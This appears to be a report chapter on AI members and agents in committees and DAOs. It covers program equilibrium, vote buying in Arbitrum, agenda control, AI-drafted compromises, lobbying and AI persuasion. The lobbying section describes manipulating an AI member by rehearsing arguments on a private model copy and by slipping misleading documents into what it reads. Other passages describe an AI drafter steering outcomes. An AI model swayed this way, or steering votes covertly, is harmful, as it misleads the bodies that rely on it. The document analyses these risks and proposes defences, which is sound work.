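If programs cast the votes, each program can check the other's promise before the vote. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) explains that players write programs that read each other's code before choosing a move, which can produce cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

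*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a short program by R. Preston McAfee that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose both traders use this program, and cooperating means voting for the partner's bill. Their code matches, so both bills pass and each trader gains 3. Neither trader can gain by switching to another program. If member 1 switches to one that always opposes B, for example, the code no longer matches, so the AI member's program opposes A and member 1 gets nothing.

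This makes a trade possible but doesn't guarantee one, because two programs that always oppose each other's bills are also in equilibrium. More generally, according to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria include every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure by itself.

Requiring identical code is also too strict. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a C++ program and a Python program would defect against each other, however similar their intentions. It describes programs that cooperate without identical code by using mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour.

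A program can also simulate its partner to see what it will do. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), one such program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. The small probability prevents the two from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain ends after 20 runs on average. With three players the method fails, because each program has to simulate two others. At the same 5 per cent, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing. Simulation would suit language models better than proofs, since nobody can currently prove from a large model's internal numbers how it will vote.

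None of this works in a mixed body unless the AI member's partner can see its code. For a language model, "code" has to include the instructions and everything else the model reads before voting. Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describe a platform that provides AI delegates to DAO voters. Its agents share one model and one set of documents, and differ only in the personality and memory stored for each user. Anyone who compared only the models could not tell two of these agents apart, even though they might vote in opposite ways.

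Reading an AI member's code helps a partner predict its vote only if the same code casts that vote, as a program can on a blockchain. If an employee signs the AI member's ballot, as may happen with SKAI, the partner cannot tell what the employee will submit, even with a perfect understanding of the system. Digital fingerprints like Cybergov's help expose a substitution, but only after the vote.

Finally, the principal must be unable to change the code between the deal and the vote. Event Horizon lets users override their agents or give them new instructions at any time, and the company can also intervene directly. These powers keep people in control, but they make an agent's promise only as reliable as its user and the company. A principal could instead lock only the vote it has traded, but then it couldn't change that vote if it learned something bad about the bill before the meeting.

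Member 1 is a person with no code to read, so inspection can secure only the AI member's half of the deal. The committee could still benefit from inspection by voting on B first, so that Member 1 supports B before the AI member has to deliver its vote on A. The trader whose promise is easier to check should deliver last.

There is less evidence on how language models behave when they can read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which the models both cooperated with and deceived each other. It also cites research showing that being able to simulate another player can leave the players worse off by making new threats possible.

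### What an AI member has to trade

The example assumes that the AI member is worse off if bill A passes. A system with no interests of its own loses nothing, so it needs no compensation for its vote. But the vote is still valuable to member 1, and the AI member's principal can ask for something in return, which makes the trade one between member 1 and the principal.

An AI member instructed to do what is best for the whole committee would be a poor trader. In the first version of the example, each bill raises the group's total by 1, so the AI member would vote for A without asking for anything in return. Member 1 would take the gain of 5 and then vote against B, and B would fail. To get both bills passed, the AI member would have to threaten to oppose A, and be ready to let a good bill fail if member 1 refused. The same instruction works much better in the second version. The AI member would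 oppose both bills and turn down the trade, which a self-interested member would accept even though it lowers the group's total by 8.

In Event Horizon, each agent represents one user and is meant to vote as that user would have voted by hand. But trading votes means voting against the user's preference on one of the bills, so a good trade could look like a mistake. The agent would also need to know how strongly the user feels about each bill. A user who would lose 2 from bill A and gain 5 from bill B should accept the trade, but one who would lose 6 from A for the same gain should refuse it, even though both would vote the same way on each bill.

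### Votes for sale in the Arbitrum DAO

In some DAOs, people can buy votes openly. Holders of the ARB token vote on the spending and rules of Arbitrum, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum, and can rent out those votes through a marketplace called LobbyFi. Colebrander and Nave explain in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which sells the whole block for one proposal at a time, at a fixed price or by auction. More than 92 per cent of the votes LobbyFi held in Arbitrum came from a single account.

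The best-known sale was in an election for three seats on a committee overseeing OpCo, a new body set up to carry out the DAO's strategy. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion*, an account called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH, or about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes and used them to support Joseph Schiarizzi. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15 per cent of their value. LobbyFi had estimated that a seat would earn its holder about 66 ETH in pay and bonuses.

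Schiarizzi lost, finishing fourth with 26.3 million votes, behind a third-placed candidate with 40.7 million, according to the tally in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* for voting from 27 March to 3 April 2025. Without the purchased votes he would have had about 7 million and finished sixth, if nobody else had voted differently.

But other people did vote differently. SEEDgov, a group that votes on behalf of token holders, wrote that the purchase had turned the election from a choice of the best candidates into a strategic vote. It gave all its votes to three candidates to help them stay ahead of the purchased block, and thought most other delegates were doing the same. The final margin therefore can't show whether the purchase would have succeeded if nobody had noticed it.

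None of the reports of the sale identifies an AI as buyer, seller or candidate, but the buyer's account is anonymous and software may have controlled it. Event Horizon, which controlled 7 million ARB votes delegated from the DAO's treasury, chose not to vote in the election. By May 2025 it had moved to voting through AI agents, and L2BEAT asked the DAO in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* to approve that change and consider reducing the pool to 100,000 votes. The LobbyFi case is evidence of what happens when votes are cheap to buy, and an AI delegate with money could presumably buy them the same way.

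Because the ballot was secret, Schiarizzi could not check that anyone had cast the purchased votes for him. He said he had not asked for them and knew about them only because the buyer told him. Secret ballots can discourage vote buying because no one can verify how a vote was cast, but they also prevent honest traders from building a reputation for keeping their promises.

In theory, a market for votes can do much more damage. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models members who buy and sell votes before deciding a single yes-or-no question. If any votes are traded in the model's equilibrium, one member ends up controlling the decision, and the group can do worse than under simple majority voting. The block purchased in the Arbitrum case was about 9 per cent of the votes cast, far short of control. Colebrander and Nave estimate that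 an attacker would need about 200 million votes to force through a harmful proposal reliably, while vote markets and token lenders together could supply about 75 million.

The Arbitrum Foundation said it would prefer to discourage vote buying and punish proven cases, but left the decision to the DAO. Many delegates opposed a ban because they expected it to push buyers into private deals. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* instead proposed dropping the limit on how many of their own votes candidates could cast for themselves, because vote-buying services had made the limit impossible to enforce. The DAO adopted new procedures for a trial period, and Arbitrum DAO's *The ArbitrumDAO's Procedures* (2026) reports that a later version had passed by April 2026.

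In a later election, for the council that can make emergency changes to the network, the security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes to show that it was possible, and promised to resign if elected. A delegate put the price at 1.4 ETH, according to the discussion in blockful's *Governance Security*. Delegates who had not yet voted then pushed blockful out of the winning places. In both elections, delegates had time to respond because the purchase became public before voting closed. A buyer could prevent this by waiting until the last hour. AGV, an Arbitrum body with an elected council, proposed a reconfirmation procedure for any seat in its 2026 election decided by purchased votes, which could apply even if the purchase was discovered after voting closed.

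## Who sets the agenda and drafts the proposals

A package vote can protect a trade only if the agenda setter agrees to put both bills in one motion. Agenda setters decide which proposals members vote on, in what wording and in what order, and they can often steer the result without voting. An AI system that plans meetings or drafts motions may therefore have more influence than an AI member that only votes.

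### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose a committee of two people and an AI member must choose one of three sites for an office. They rank the sites as follows:

- Human 1: x, y, z
- Human 2: y, z, x
- AI member: z, x, y

Human 1 and the AI member prefer site x to site y, both humans prefer y to z, and Human 2 and the AI member prefer z to x. Every site therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the committee votes on two sites and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants x can get it by holding the vote between y and z first, because y wins that vote and then loses to x.

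Members who look ahead can vote tactically, but the chair can still get any site she wants. Suppose z comes last. Human 1 can see that x would lose to z in the final vote and that y would beat z, so Human 1 votes for y in the first round and y wins. When members vote this way, the winner is the site that beats the one brought in last, so a chair who wants x can get it by bringing in y last. She needs to know whether the members vote tactically, and an AI system with a record of their past votes could help her find out.

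Cycles like this are uncommon when there are only three options. If each of three members is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. Cycles are much more likely when a decision has several dimensions, such as the size of a budget and its division among departments. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a setter can then exploit cycles to reach any outcome.

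McKelvey (1979) extended the result in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showing that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point in a space of options with several dimensions to almost any other. The theorem assumes that each member's preferences vary continuously across the space and that no two members have the same preferences in any part of it. It also assumes that members vote at each step for the option they prefer, without considering later votes. It does not cover decisions on a single dimension where everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, because there the median member's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

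A committee dividing $90,000 shows how bad the destination can be. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | Human 1 | Human 2 | AI member | Who supports the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| After vote 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | Both people |
| After vote 2 | 46 | 0 | 1 | Human 1 and the AI member |
| After vote 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Human 2 and the AI member |

A majority supports each change, yet all three members end up far worse off than they began, and most of the money is unspent. McKelvey notes that an agenda can lead even to outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

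AI members that run on the same model may break the condition that no two members have the same preferences. If members with identical preferences form a majority, their favourite option beats every other one, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

Real agendas probably don't move outcomes as far as the theorem allows. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, find that steering a vote towards the centre of the members' views is much easier than steering it away, and that plausible agendas will usually end near the centre.

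### A setter who adapts

Voters who look ahead limit an agenda setter who must fix the whole agenda in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this protection can disappear if the setter may choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. An AI system would be well suited to setting the agenda this way because it could redraft the next motion within seconds.

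In one of their examples, the setter has no vote and prefers policies in the order w, x, y, z. The present policy is z, and there are three voters:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

All three prefer z to w, but with three rounds of voting the setter still gets w. With one round left, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the present one. So w replaces x, x replaces y, and y replaces z. By the same reasoning, starting from z with two rounds left leads to x.

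In the first round, the setter proposes y. The voters know they will end up with x if they reject it and w if they accept it. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. The setter then proposes x and finally w, and both pass for the same reason. No voter has made a mistake. Voters 1 and 3 could have kept z by agreeing to reject every proposal, but in the model they cannot commit to that.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite policy if and only if the choice is "manipulable". A choice is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Choices with three or more dimensions almost always meet this condition in the standard model, and so does dividing money. When the setter can combine a policy with payments to members, three rounds are enough under simple majority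 rule.

A rule that gives some member a veto can stop the setter, and so can unlimited time. Ali and colleagues discuss other research which finds that a setter is much weaker when members can always reopen the question, so a setter benefits from a deadline. In the model, everybody also knows everybody's preferences, and only the setter can make proposals. An AI system that prepared the agenda would have much less power on a board where any director can move an amendment.

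### Take it or leave it

Agenda setters can also benefit when there is only one vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and makes voters one offer. If voters reject it, the status quo stays in force and no new proposer is chosen at random.

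Suppose a company spends $0.2 million a year on training. On its three-member committee, the two human members want to spend $0.3 million and $0.9 million, and the AI member wants to spend $0.6 million. Each member prefers whichever amount is closer to its own figure. The AI member will accept anything up to $1.0 million, which is as far above $0.6 million as the current $0.2 million is below it. The member who wants $0.9 million will also accept $1.0 million, so the setter can get that amount. In general, if the median member wants m and the status quo q is lower, the limit is 2m − q.

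If someone moves the AI member's position to $0.5 million, the limit falls to $0.8 million. The budget changes by twice as much as the AI member's position. A principal who wanted more spending could raise the AI member's position to $0.9 million, which would raise the limit to $1.6 million. Raising the position further would have no effect, because the person at $0.9 million would then be the median.

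A worse status quo gives the setter more power. If rejecting the offer meant spending nothing on training, the setter could get up to $1.2 million. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can spend some money without asking them. If the setter could spend $0.4 million without a vote, the most it could get would fall from $1.0 million to $0.8 million. Two members would prefer the lower amount, and the third would be no worse off.

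Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the status quo, which is the fallback if a proposal fails. Oregon, for instance, calculated the fallback for school budgets from a 1916 figure that grew by 6 per cent a year. On a board, the drafter may be able to influence the fallback, for example by writing a contract that lapses unless directors renew it.

The model depends on strong assumptions, including that the setter knows the members' preferences and faces no rival proposals. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. If any member could propose $0.6 million as an amendment, it would beat every other amount.

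### Agenda work that needs no vote

Few boards would give an AI system complete control of the agenda, but many ordinary secretarial tasks carry some of the setter's power.

Part of setting the agenda is choosing the items. If a board has time for six of the 20 items that managers and directors submit, there are 38,760 possible selections. Leaving an item out preserves the status quo without anyone voting for it. Members can detect this only if they see a list of everything submitted, with a reason for each omission. After a year, they could check whether some people's items wait longer than others'. Giving any two members the right to add an item would help even if nobody checked the list.

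An AI system that summarizes board papers has a different kind of discretion, over which facts directors notice. Board packs often run to hundreds of pages, according to Board Intelligence (2025), which sells a tool called Insight Driver to help directors with them. An accurate summary can still omit a risk that would have changed a vote.

Spot checks are a practical defence against misleading summaries. If seven directors each read a different paper in full from a pack of 20, and would notice if its summary were misleading, they would have a 35 per cent chance of catching a single misleading summary. If one occurred at every meeting, they would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one over five meetings. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* suggests that directors can also run their own AI tools on old board papers to look for inconsistencies and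 overlooked risks. That would let them check managers as well as the managers' software.

Whoever drafts a motion chooses the amount, the wording, what else goes into the package and what happens if the motion fails. Board Intelligence also sells Report Writer, which produces board reports from management's documents (Board Intelligence, October 2025). A company could therefore use one supplier's software both to write the reports and to help directors read them, and the two tools might share blind spots.

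To detect slanted drafting, directors could ask for the instructions behind a draft and the versions that managers rejected, or give the same brief to another supplier's system. Jørgensen (2026), in *AI raises the standard of board oversight*, recommends that managers disclose the data and assumptions behind an AI-assisted proposal, and where they applied their own judgement or overrode the AI. A colleague's endorsement may also help. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters*, modelled voters who are unsure what the setter wants but can rely on credible endorsements. A director who wants less spending learns more about a budget from a frugal colleague's support than from a fluent summary.

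Predicting support may be the hardest task to monitor, because nothing about it appears in the papers. In the training example, suppose the setter knows only that the median member's figure is equally likely to be anywhere from $0.4 million to $0.8 million. The setter's best offer is $0.8 million, which passes three-quarters of the time, and the expected budget is $0.65 million. If an AI system could give the setter the exact figure, the setter would always propose the largest budget that member would accept. The expected budget would be $1.0 million, and the median member would gain nothing over the status quo.

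Real predictions are less exact, though they can be good. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) cites a system that predicted legislators' votes with 91.8 per cent accuracy. Legislators who follow a party line are probably easier to predict than company directors. A long run of motions that pass with no votes to spare might mean that someone is using such predictions, but a closely divided board could produce the same pattern. It would be simpler to require that any forecast go to every member than to look for signs of its use.

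### The Lloyds agent

In April 2026, according to Birchall, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London stock market, to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. Board Intelligence supplied the agent. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International about a trial of AI tools that help people prepare for discussions through faster analysis and a wider range of perspectives.

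*Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* (Quinn) reports that the agent can read confidential material and that its supplier trained it for subjects including cybersecurity, financial analysis and acquisitions. The agent has no vote, and so far Lloyds has mainly used it to help executives prepare for meetings. Pippa Begg of Board Intelligence called this "step one" and said a later version might interrupt a meeting to disagree.

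The published accounts don't make clear how much control the agent has over the agenda. Birchall mentions agenda planning, but Putland's statement does not, and neither explains who reviews the agent's suggestions or whether directors can see what the agent would leave out.

Executives are the main users, and they usually write the proposals that directors are supposed to question. An agent with access to the board's papers could help executives anticipate objections, which might lead to better proposals or to proposals that are just good enough to pass. Jørgensen, who works for the supplier, warns that AI may strengthen some boards' tendency to accept management's recommendations.

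### Compromises written by AI

An AI system can also look for a proposal that nobody has thought of. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. It drafted a group statement from people's written opinions, collected their criticisms and revised the draft. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. It sought one statement for a whole group, whereas a committee member may need only enough support to win.

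Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, designed a method for building such a majority around a text. Each member starts alone with an ideal sentence. A program turns every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, which places it in a space where sentences with similar meanings should be close together. The distance between sentences A and B is

d(A, B) = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

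where θ is the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Briman and colleagues assume that members prefer sentences closer to their own.

The AI mediator then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one coalition at random, with adjustable odds that can favour those near the centre of opinion or those far from it, and pairs it with the nearest other coalition.
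2. It finds the average of the two coalitions' positions, giving more weight to the larger coalition.
3. A language model writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts, and the mediator proposes the one closest to that average.
4. Members of both coalitions vote, and those who join the new text form a coalition around it.

The process stops when one coalition contains a majority. In the simplest version, a member accepts any text closer to its ideal than the status quo is. In a more flexible version, it sometimes accepts one further away. Members may be free to move individually, or a coalition may have "discipline", meaning nobody can leave unless enough of its members approve the new text.

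All the members in the tests were simulated. GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote both their ideal sentences about global warming and the compromises. Two other models led to the same conclusions. With the best instructions, a majority formed after an average of 4.8 proposals. The average was 7.5 when the model wrote one sentence instead of ten to choose from, and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences. Each proposal can join only two coalitions, so a group of 20 would need at least nine proposals. These averages must therefore come from groups of about ten.

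Coalition discipline kept the final text closer to what its supporters wanted most. But when members also refused every text worse for them than the status quo, some groups had still not formed a majority after 10,000 proposals, while groups with more flexible members always formed one.

The tests show that the procedure can produce a majority when members behave as the model assumes, but not that people would accept the texts. Closeness in meaning is an imperfect guide to preference, since "tax carbon heavily" and "tax carbon lightly" are similar sentences that could divide a committee. In the tests, the mediator also knows every member's true ideal text, but a person who expected the mediator to average everyone's views would have a reason to exaggerate.

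A small example from Briman and colleagues also shows how much the mediator decides. Members A, B and C are all far from the status quo. A and B are 3 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. The mediator proposes a text halfway between B and C, both accept, and the process stops with A left out. A text halfway between A and B would also have won a majority.

If the mediator is equally likely to start with any coalition and pairs it with its nearest neighbour, B and C win together two-thirds of the time and A and B win together one-third. A mediator whose principal favoured A could start with A every time. Every proposal would still be a compromise that its supporters preferred to the status quo.

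### Tracing a clause to its source

Researchers can test whose views an AI drafter favours. Van Mulders and colleagues describe PoliCon, a 2026 test based on 2,225 European Parliament records, in which models with no special training leaned towards the positions of dominant parties. In their own Digital Pantheon project, they built a way to trace each part of an AI-written agreement to the party it came from.

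The project simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The researchers trained three versions of one language model, each on the manifesto of one governing party (the N-VA, CD&V or Open Vld). The models discussed 22 policy areas over four rounds. The largest party usually leads such talks, so the N-VA's model also drafted the agreement, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. The researchers gave it the parties' Banzhaf indices so that it would take their voting power into account.

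A different model then compared the final agreement with the manifestos and the parties' opening positions. It also checked whether each measure appeared in the agreement the real parties signed. The table gives results from three simulations, which produced about 876 classified points each.

| Source of the measure | Share of all measures | Fully or partly in the real agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A party's manifesto, intact | 43.7% | 53% |
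| A party's manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 47% |
| A combination of manifestos | 13.7% | 59% |
| A party's opening position, but not its manifesto | 6.8% | 41% |
| None of these | 22.1% | 25% |

More than a fifth of the measures came from no party, including an invented target of 1.15 per cent of national income for education. A tired committee could easily pass a clause like that in a long document, and tracing each measure to its source would at least draw attention to it.

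Van Mulders and colleagues gave a party three points for each measure that survived intact, two for a weakened one and one for a share in a combination. The N-VA received 40 per cent of the points, CD&V 32 per cent and Open Vld 28 per cent, and the order was the same in every simulation. Their shares of the coalition's seats were 50, 27 and 23 per cent. But the coalition held 70 of the 124 seats in parliament and would have lost its majority if any of the three had left, which might suggest an equal division. The simulated result lies between that and a division by seats.

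The N-VA's lead may be partly due to the choice of drafter. In early trials, moderate parties did better when the drafter had no party training, even though that drafter received the same power indices. Repeating the talks with each party's model as drafter would show how much drafting helps a party. The score also gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on the whole education budget, and no person checked the second model's labels. The match with the real agreement is also hard to interpret because the negotiators' underlying model dates from 2025, and its training data may have included that agreement.

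A mixed body could still use the method on its own documents. If members wrote down their positions before an AI system drafted a motion, they could trace each clause to a member or find that it came from none of them. Tracing would not reveal a good compromise that the system had considered and left out.

### Finding an agreement and choosing one

The training budget shows how the benefit of a good mediator and the danger of a biased one can both come from the ability to find a proposal that a majority will accept. Suppose the committee is stuck at $0.2 million because nobody has made such a proposal. The members' distances from their preferred amounts add up to $1.2 million. An AI system that proposes $0.6 million cuts that total to $0.6 million. One that proposes $1.0 million also gets a majority, but the total is again $1.2 million, so the members taken together are no closer to what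 they want.

A committee that judged an AI system by how often the system's proposals passed would rate both systems equally. It would learn more by asking for several drafts. If the system offered $0.4 million, $0.6 million and $0.8 million, the $0.6 million draft would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

With more complicated proposals, the drafts might form a cycle like the one among the three office sites. Drawing the voting order at random would then give each draft the same chance of winning. But the system would still have chosen which drafts to write, so members would also need the right to add their own.

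## How outsiders lobby human and AI members

A company that wants a committee's approval can offer the members something for their votes or try to persuade them, even if it has no seat and no say over the agenda. An AI member may have no use for money, but this protects the committee less than it might seem to.

### The price of a majority

Suppose five people decide by majority vote whether to give a supplier a contract, and none of them cares which way the vote goes. The supplier offers payments for yes votes. A rival firm sees these offers, makes its own, and will spend up to $60,000 to block the contract. Each member then takes the better offer. The payments could be legal, such as campaign donations in a legislature, rather than bribes.

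If the supplier pays only three members, the rival can win the two unpaid members for a token sum and needs just one more. The supplier must therefore pay each of the three $60,000, for a total of $180,000. If the supplier pays all five, the rival has to win over three paid members, so $20,000 each is enough and the total falls to $100,000. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that a larger coalition than necessary can be cheaper in this way when the losing side always gets a last chance to respond.

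The table adds two committees in which an AI member that nobody can pay replaces one of the people.

| Committee | People paid | Paid people the rival must win over | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 1 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| | 4 | 2 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| | 5 | 3 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Four people and an AI that always votes no | 3 | 1 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
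| | 4 | 2 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Four people and an AI that always votes yes | 2 | 1 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| | 3 | 2 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| | 4 | 3 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

An AI member that always votes no raises the supplier's lowest cost from $100,000 to $120,000, and one that always votes yes lowers it to $80,000. A supplier who can't predict the AI's vote but wants to be certain of winning has to plan for a no. Someone who could switch the AI from no to yes would save the supplier $40,000, twice what each member of the all-human committee received. But if the rival could also bid for that person's help, the AI's vote would cost $20,000 like any other.

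Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, study the same contest under many voting rules. They find that the price of a member's vote has little to do with the member's Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik power. For example, if one principal sells the votes of all three identical AI members on the board of nine, the supplier's cheapest plan is to pay the principal $36,000 and each of the six people $12,000. The principal gets three times as much as a person, although the bloc's Banzhaf measure is five times a person's.

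These prices depend heavily on who bids last. Le Breton and colleagues also describe a model by Dekel and co-authors in which the two sides can keep raising their offers. If members are indifferent, the side with the larger budget wins, so the supplier would need just over $60,000.

The cheapest number of members to pay also depends on their own views. If each of the five would want more than $60,000 to overcome a dislike of the contract, paying three would be cheapest again, because every extra supporter would cost so much. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out how the cheapest coalition varies with members' preferences and found a mistake in one of the original conditions. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and fixed the condition by adding an assumption.

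### Payments that nobody collects

An outsider with no rival may be able to buy a decision for almost nothing when members care about the result. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green area together. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and fill it with houses. All three neighbours oppose the sale, which needs two votes and would cost each of them $10,000.

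The developer promises each neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$9,999.99 |

In the middle row, a yes vote causes the sale and costs the neighbour $10,000, but the developer makes up the loss. Voting yes is therefore a cent better whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is pivotal and the developer owes three cents in total. The neighbours lose $30,000 between them, and the developer would go ahead even if she gained only $1,000.

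The neighbours have to believe she would pay. If exactly two of them voted yes, both votes would be pivotal and she would owe $20,000. A neighbour who doubted her would be risking $10,000 for a cent by voting yes. Dal Bó assumes she can commit to paying, and suggests that a large company dealing with one committee after another might keep such promises to protect its reputation. In a DAO, a program might hold the money and pay it out according to the recorded votes, which would make the promise easier to believe.

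The developer must also be able to see how each neighbour voted. Otherwise she can pay only according to the result, which Dal Bó calculates would cost her about $20,000. The method also fails if approval must be unanimous, because every yes vote is then pivotal. Discussion doesn't help the neighbours, since each still does better by voting yes, but an enforceable agreement to fine anyone who votes yes would.

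One incorruptible AI member may make no difference. Suppose four people and an AI that always votes no decide by majority, and the developer makes the same offer to the four people. All four vote yes, but only three votes are needed, so no single vote is pivotal and she still pays almost nothing. If the quota were four, she would need all four people and would have to pay $40,000. According to Dal Bó, if a fraction f of any committee's members refuse all payments, a quota of 1 − f is enough to prevent an outsider from capturing the committee for free.

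An AI member or delegate that works for a principal's financial interest could be an easier target than a person. A person might take offence at the developer's offer or suspect a trick, while a system that only compared the two columns would vote yes every time. But if all three voters were copies of one system, and the system took into account that its copies would choose as it did, it would compare the outcome of three no votes with that of three yes votes and refuse the offer.

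### Routes to an AI member's vote

An outsider who can't pay an AI member can still try to change its vote through its principal, its developer, the documents it reads or the arguments it is given.

The most direct way to lobby an AI member is to lobby its principal. A mining company that needs a board's approval might invite a minister to lunch, or offer a consultancy to the manager who writes the AI member's instructions. On a board like Samruk-Kazyna's, several people have some control over the AI member's vote, and the other directors might not know which of these people a lobbyist has approached.

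The developer of a model has less control over any one vote but affects many more votes. If a developer changed how its models weigh the risks of nuclear power, every board that used those models might notice a difference. An industry could therefore find it worthwhile to lobby one developer instead of hundreds of boards. It couldn't be sure of the effect, though, because each principal adds its own instructions and documents.

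Outsiders also write much of what committees read, such as market studies, consultation responses and legal opinions. A busy director may skim a 300-page submission, but an AI member can process all of it, so outsiders may gain more than they used to from submitting long documents full of favourable evidence. They may also try to place misleading material among the documents, so the body needs to control who can add documents and check where they came from. SKAI reportedly doesn't use the open internet, so a lobbyist would have to get a document into the fund's own data or the board's papers.

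A lobbyist can also tailor an argument to a particular AI member, just as lobbyists stress jobs to one politician and taxes to another. If an AI member's published instructions favour domestic producers, the lobbyist will begin with them. This isn't necessarily bad, because a proposal that really meets the instructions deserves that member's support.

### Rehearsing an argument

A lobbyist with access to the same model as an AI member can test arguments on it before presenting one, which is rarely possible with people. Suppose each draft of an argument has a 5 per cent chance of persuading the model, independently of the others. A lobbyist who tries 50 drafts on a private copy has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 5 per cent for a lobbyist who presents a single untested draft.

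The winning draft might still fail at the meeting. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the lobbyist would need to test a promising draft several times. The private copy would also lack the board's confidential papers, and perhaps its instructions. But even if a successful draft worked only half the time at the meeting, the lobbyist's overall chance would be 46 per cent, about nine times that of an untested draft.

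If several AI members run on the same model, a lobbyist may need to rehearse an argument only once to prepare for all of them. Suppose an argument has a 40 per cent chance of persuading each of the three AI members on a nine-member board. The chance of persuading all three is 6.4 per cent if their responses are independent and 40 per cent if they always respond alike. A lobbyist who already has two human supporters needs all three AI votes for a majority, and would much prefer members that respond alike.

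With four human supporters, the lobbyist needs only one AI vote. The chance that at least one AI member agrees is 78 per cent if the members are independent and 40 per cent if they are identical. Identical AI members therefore make it easier to pass an unpopular proposal but harder to win the last vote for one that has nearly enough support. Rehearsal helps in both cases, but the lobbyist has to do more of it with independent models.

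### How well AI persuades people

AI can also do the lobbying. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several of the best language models with five groups of human persuaders. They studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten questions of British policy. Each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

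The table gives the average change in agreement compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected people | Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
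| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the policies, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their own improvement after coaching was only about one point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 when Hackenburg and colleagues compared each result with the AI's performance in the same study. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a comparison that pools several studies.)

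A change of a few points on a scale may not change a vote, but Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many opponents of a policy ended up supporting it. The AI persuaded 48 per cent of them, while the human groups persuaded between 24 and 34 per cent. If those rates applied to a board, and each director decided independently, the AI would have a 47 per cent chance of persuading at least two of three opposed directors, and the best human group would have a 27 per cent chance.

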